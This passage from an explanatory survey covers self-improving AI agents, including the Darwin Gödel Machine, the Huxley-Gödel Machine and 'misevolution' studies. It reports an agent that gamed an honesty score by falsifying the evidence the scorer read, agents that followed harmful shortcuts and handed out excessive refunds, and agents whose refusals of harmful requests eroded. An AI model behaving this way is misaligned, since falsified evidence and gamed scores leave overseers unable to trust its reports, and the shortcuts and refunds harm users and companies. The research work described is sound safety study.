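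Testing the final candidate on data not used in the search can reveal a problem that code inspection misses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The best evolved probes improved less on test data than expected from their scores during the search, and some of the search had involved unintentional exploits. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses held-out tasks to compare agents' measured gains with their performance under more realistic conditions. However, held-out data is a fair test only if it doesn't also guide the search.

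Formal proof is the strictest check in these experiments. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Kakeya sets (sets that contain a line in every direction) in spaces with finitely many points. They scored each construction by its average size across many large primes, so a trick that worked for only one prime would not be enough. Another AI system, Deep Think, then derived formulas for the sizes of promising sets, and the researchers checked these against the sizes they had computed for several primes.

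In one case the mathematicians used a third system, AlphaProof, to turn the argument into a proof that the program Lean could verify step by step. Such a proof covers every case of the theorem, including primes the evaluator never tried. This was possible only because the argument was simple enough and Lean's library already contained the necessary mathematics. In four dimensions the argument involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the mathematicians checked the proof by hand.

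## Do self-modifying agents built on language models fail in the same ways?

AlphaEvolve uses a language model to improve other programs, while the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses one to improve its own code. It borrows the idea of self-rewriting code from the original Gödel machine, but tests each rewrite on coding tasks instead of proving that it will help.

### An archive of coding agents

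Each agent in this system consists of a language model and the code around it, which contains the instructions, the tools and the order of the steps. The agent can rewrite this code but not the model. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. From there, the system repeats a cycle, which Zhang and colleagues ran 80 times per experiment:

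1. It draws a parent from the archive, which holds every working agent so far.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, whatever its score.

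The odds of becoming a parent are proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solved half its tasks and already has nine such children gets a weight of 0.050. An agent that solved only 20 percent but has no children gets 0.047, so the two are almost equally likely to be chosen.

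Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported in Python projects, and Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions of the system with parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
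| First agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent wrote every change, the system still achieved 19 points of its 30-point gain on SWE-bench and 14 points of its 24-point gain on Polyglot, so more than half of the gain didn't require an agent that had become better at modifying code. Self-modification accounted for the remaining 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. It also raised the share of new agents that could still edit code from 32.5 to 51.3 percent.

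Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because one bad change spoiled the starting point for all later ones. The archive also kept agents whose value only became clear later. Two agents in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, but each had a descendant that outperformed every earlier agent. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

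The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7 percent on the full benchmark, where the first agent scored 14.2. Some of this drop probably reflects luck, since the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate an agent's ability. The gain was still repeatable, as three complete runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent on the search tasks, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Zhang and colleagues did these repeats only on Polyglot; a single SWE-bench run takes about two weeks.

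The improvements also carried over to other settings, though unevenly. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot tasks, twice as many as the first agent. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 percent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 percent for the first agent using the same model. But the Polyglot advantage of the agent evolved on that benchmark shrank to 1.2 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which suggests that much of its improvement was specific to the model used in the search.

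### A protected score with unprotected evidence

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues selected agents by a score meant to measure honest reporting, and one agent reached a perfect score without becoming more honest. This resembles H59, the EURISKO heuristic that took credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

| | EURISKO | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| What the program could rewrite | Heuristics, their Worth, the lists of discoverers and the control code | The agent's own code, including code that produced the evidence for its score |
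| What it could not rewrite | Nothing at first, later a small protected layer | The scoring code, the archive and the method of choosing parents |
| What was false | The list of discoverers | The evidence that the scoring code read |
| Who noticed | Lenat, after close monitoring | The researchers |

Lenat protected part of EURISKO only after H59 had appeared. Zhang and colleagues protected the scoring code from the beginning and hid it from the agents, but the agent didn't need to change that code to game the score. As with H59, the protected code would also have had to keep the record of what the agent did to prevent this. Hiding the scoring code still helped, because agents gamed the score more often when they could read it.

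### Good agents with poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine prefers parents with high coding scores on the assumption that an agent that codes well will be good at improving its own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption and found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants become.

This is local-global divergence across generations. Each version of the agent is a part of the system, and its benchmark score determines how many descendants it gets, but the system-level reward depends only on the final agent. Suppose a change adds hundreds of lines of special cases, which help an agent solve two more tasks but make its code much harder to edit. Even if the benchmark were perfect, the change would raise that agent's score and might lower the final agent's score.

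Wang and colleagues' alternative is to judge an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. They define an agent's clade-metaproductivity as the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the search ends. Nobody can know this value during the search, so they estimate it by pooling test results:

estimate = tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade

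Take two invented agents, A and B:

| | Own tests | Descendants' tests | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 60 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 36 of 80 (45%) |
| B | 24 of 60 (40%) | 69 of 120 (58%) | 93 of 180 (52%) |

A itself scores higher, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would tend to choose B as the next parent. The choice is partly random, so that clades with few test results are also sometimes chosen, and it becomes less random as the budget runs out.

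After every test, the system also decides whether to test an existing agent again or create a new one. It can stop testing an agent that fails its first few tests, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine runs a full batch of tests on every new agent.

To check the estimate, Wang and colleagues let each method finish its search, then compared the method's prediction for each agent with the best score among that agent's descendants. SICA, the third system in the comparison, is a self-improving coding agent. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it always makes its best-scoring agent the next editor. The correlations below give more weight to predictions based on more tests.

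| Method | Basis of the prediction | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Clade's pooled score | 0.78 | 0.63 |

With a correlation of 0.29, an agent's own score accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in how good its best descendant is. The clade estimate, with a correlation of 0.78, accounts for about 60 percent. To keep the test fair, Wang and colleagues computed the clade estimate without the branch that contained the best descendant. Without the weighting, the clade estimate's advantage on SWE-bench is much smaller, with a correlation of 0.51 against 0.44 for SICA's prediction. On Polyglot the advantage is larger, with 0.87 against 0.36 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's prediction, the better of the other two. A clade estimate also can't be used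 to judge a new agent, because it has no descendants yet.

With 800 tests per method, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's final agent solved 56.7 percent of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 53.3 percent for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a difference of only two tasks. SICA, which ran into repeated errors partway through, solved 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, the three scores were 30.5, 27.1 and 25.4 percent, in the same order. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also used less than half as much processor time as the Darwin Gödel Machine, partly because it ran tests and modifications in parallel.

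A longer search on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search, the same agent improved from 34.8 to 40.1 percent. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed system, solved 39.6 percent of those tasks with the same model, one task fewer. The search therefore improved performance on new tasks, though by less than on the tasks used for selection.

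Pooling results across a clade gives a change credit for what later changes achieve, as Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm did. It also has the same free-rider problem, because a useless change gets credit when a good one follows it. Suppose agent P makes a useless change and still solves 24 of 60 tasks, and its child C then makes a good change and solves 36. Pooling the two results raises P's estimated success rate from 40 to 50 percent. The system becomes more likely to pick P as a parent again, even though P's other children will start without C's improvement.

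Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew the true clade-metaproductivity of every agent could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. They assume that only the final agent counts, tests are repeatable, every modification uses the same resources, and finding proofs uses none. The theorem is a good reason to use clade-metaproductivity as a target, but only the correlations show how close the pooled estimate comes to it.

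### Do the later agents make better changes?

A system can produce a better agent without getting better at improving agents. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) describe a swap test for telling the difference. The researcher gives early and late versions of the improver the same agent to work on and the same budget, then tests the agents they produce. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed editor is weaker evidence because the two editors did not work from the same starting agents. It does show that letting the editor change helped over a whole run.

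Few studies run a swap test. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed to have produced a better improver, only four compared an earlier and a later one from the same starting point with equal budgets. Sixty percent of the 90 tested the result on tasks not used for selection, and 22 percent evaluated two or more repeats of the whole process. In a random sample of the studies that a person coded independently, the figures were 45 and 14 percent.

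Chen and colleagues also give examples of selection that kept approving changes without real progress. In a study where a model trained against itself, its own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy on hidden tests stayed the same. In a robotics study, one change after another passed its tests, but the robot never succeeded at the target task.

Hyperagents, a newer system, lets agents edit both their own code and the procedure for modifying it. According to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), the Hyperagents developers measured the quality of an improver's offspring separately from the improver's own task performance. In their main experiments, the outer process that evaluates and selects agents was still fixed.

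Most of the agents Hyperagents produces are weak. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) tested every new agent on ten coding tasks and gave it a full evaluation if it solved at least four. In the median run, the average agent solved 17 percent of these tasks, and only 5 percent of generations qualified for the full evaluation. Adding a model that predicts the effect of a change before the agent makes it raised the average to 29.5 percent and the share that qualified to 45 percent. But revising every draft once, without predictions, raised the average almost as much, to 29.3 percent. Combining revision and prediction raised it to 36.5 percent.

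Selection can also miss good changes. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used public trading data to track agents that store lessons from experience. The agents produced candidate updates that would have brought substantial gains on new episodes, but the updates they chose consistently achieved less.

### Losing abilities that the score leaves out

A self-improving agent may also lose good behavior that its designers took for granted. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They looked for it in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow, all of which can change. They measured safety before and after improvement, or tracked it over time, for each of these except the tools.

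In the first set of tests, models trained themselves further. One system, Absolute-Zero, has a model invent coding problems and then learn by solving them. Every model that trained on material it had generated became less safe on the benchmarks, although the material was not openly harmful. Safety declined gradually over a 200-step run. An agent trained to operate a computer lost its habit of refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

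Memory can have a similar effect without any change to the model. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent collect strategies from three rounds of SWE-bench tasks, then gave it harmful coding requests with those strategies in its instructions. In the workflow test, an automatic search spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps an agent took to write programs and kept the arrangement that solved the most coding tasks. The last column shows the effect of adding a short instruction for the memory agent to treat past experience only as a reference, and for the workflow agent to consider safety when it combined answers.

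| | Before | After | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow wrote three answers independently and combined them, favoring more detailed answers. This is sensible for an ordinary programming task, but if one answer refuses a harmful request and another complies in detail, the combining step chooses the detailed one. If each answer had a 36.3 percent chance of being a refusal, independently of the others, all three would be refusals only 4.8 percent of the time. That is close to the 5.6 percent refusal rate that Shao and colleagues observed, though refusals of the same request are unlikely to be fully independent.

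These are cases of reward misspecification. The coding benchmark gave points for working programs and none for refusing harmful requests, so the search did not favor agents that still refused them.

In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent stored its past actions with the customers' ratings. It behaved well for more than 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it had begun to offer refunds far too readily. The stored lesson works like an overgeneral rule in a classifier system because it covers both customers who deserve a refund and customers who don't, and earns a high score from both. The rating is also misspecified, since it leaves out what the refund costs the company.

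Shao and colleagues also gave seven models memories in which a shortcut had worked. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the shortcut in more than 60 percent of cases, against the interests of the user or the company. Without the memories, no model did. The added instruction lowered the average rate from 71.8 to 51.4 percent. Because the researchers wrote the memories, the experiment shows how agents respond to misleading experience, but not how often they would collect it in ordinary use.

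In the tool tests, an agent wrote a tool for a harmless task and could then reuse it on a similar task that needed more care. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases on average. In some of these cases the tool was flawed, and in others the tool was sound but the agent skipped a necessary check. Agents also rarely rejected outside software that contained hidden malicious code. The best of six models refused 7.3 percent of such projects, and 69 percent when explicitly told to assess their safety. The tool results are less informative about self-improvement than the memory and workflow results, because they measure how often agents are unsafe but don't show that the agents had become less safe.

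A round of safety training also failed to fully restore one Absolute-Zero model's safety score, which rose from 59.5 to 62.75 percent but stayed below its original level.

### Follow-up studies in 2026

Later work supports the main finding. *SEABench* (2026) paired self-improving agents with similar agents that did not change, and found the self-improving ones significantly more vulnerable to safety failures across several kinds of task and harm. The benchmark searches for situations that cause failures, so its results are better evidence of a difference between the paired agents than of how often failures occur in normal use. It also attributes failures to the improvement process as a whole, not to specific changes. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) narrows the cause by keeping the editor and the editing procedure fixed, so only the selected program differs.

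*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) examines how an agent can complete a task in an unsafe way, save the method as a reusable skill, and apply it again later. One of the paper's safeguards blocks this spread, and a variant of it keeps the agent nearly as useful as one without safeguards. The paper recommends checks at every stage, from writing a skill to reusing it. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) found that bad habits learned from a corrupted benchmark also persisted through later generations.

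### How far the comparison with early systems holds

Classifier systems, EURISKO and the new agents all keep whatever scores well, and in each a part can score well for the wrong reason. An important objection to the comparison is that the early rules could not represent the program that evaluated them. Mutation changes a classifier rule without information about how the program computes the rule's strength, and even EURISKO kept H59 without having predicted its score. A language model can read a description of the evaluator, work out what it rewards, and write a change intended to score well.

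The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence for this objection. Hiding the scoring code changed how often its agents gamed the score, which would not have happened if they varied blindly. Zhang and colleagues give no figures for this comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown. The comparison also doesn't show why an agent made any particular change, since an agent may make a change for some unrelated reason and selection will keep it if the score goes up. A more direct experiment would give some agents a false description of the scoring code. If their changes then suited the false description, they would be using what they had read.

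Language models also make larger changes than random mutation does. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents per run, compared with thousands of bodies in one of Sims's runs, but each change could add a new tool or procedure. *SpecBench* (2026) points out that in coding loops like these, a single edit can pass every test and still violate the specification.

The same abilities make some new remedies possible. EURISKO had no means of understanding an instruction that H59 should be credited only for its own work, but Shao and colleagues reduced several failures by adding a sentence or two of instructions. None of these instructions restored the agents' original behavior, however, and the agent in the honesty experiment reached its perfect score despite an instruction that ruled out the change it made.

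The new agents can also lose good behavior they started with. A language model already tends to refuse harmful requests because its developers trained it to. If the new score doesn't reward that tendency, it can disappear even when no part of the agent gets credit it hasn't earned. This kind of loss has no close parallel in classifier systems, which usually start with random rules and so have no good habits for selection to destroy.

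In one respect, the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines modify themselves less thoroughly than EURISKO did. Their agents rewrite the code around a language model, but the model that writes the changes stays the same, and so does the outer search. A run therefore doesn't alter the model's tendencies. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting future agents retrain the model as well. The benchmark score would then also shape the model, and Shao and colleagues' self-training experiments suggest that the model could become less safe even if its training material looked harmless.
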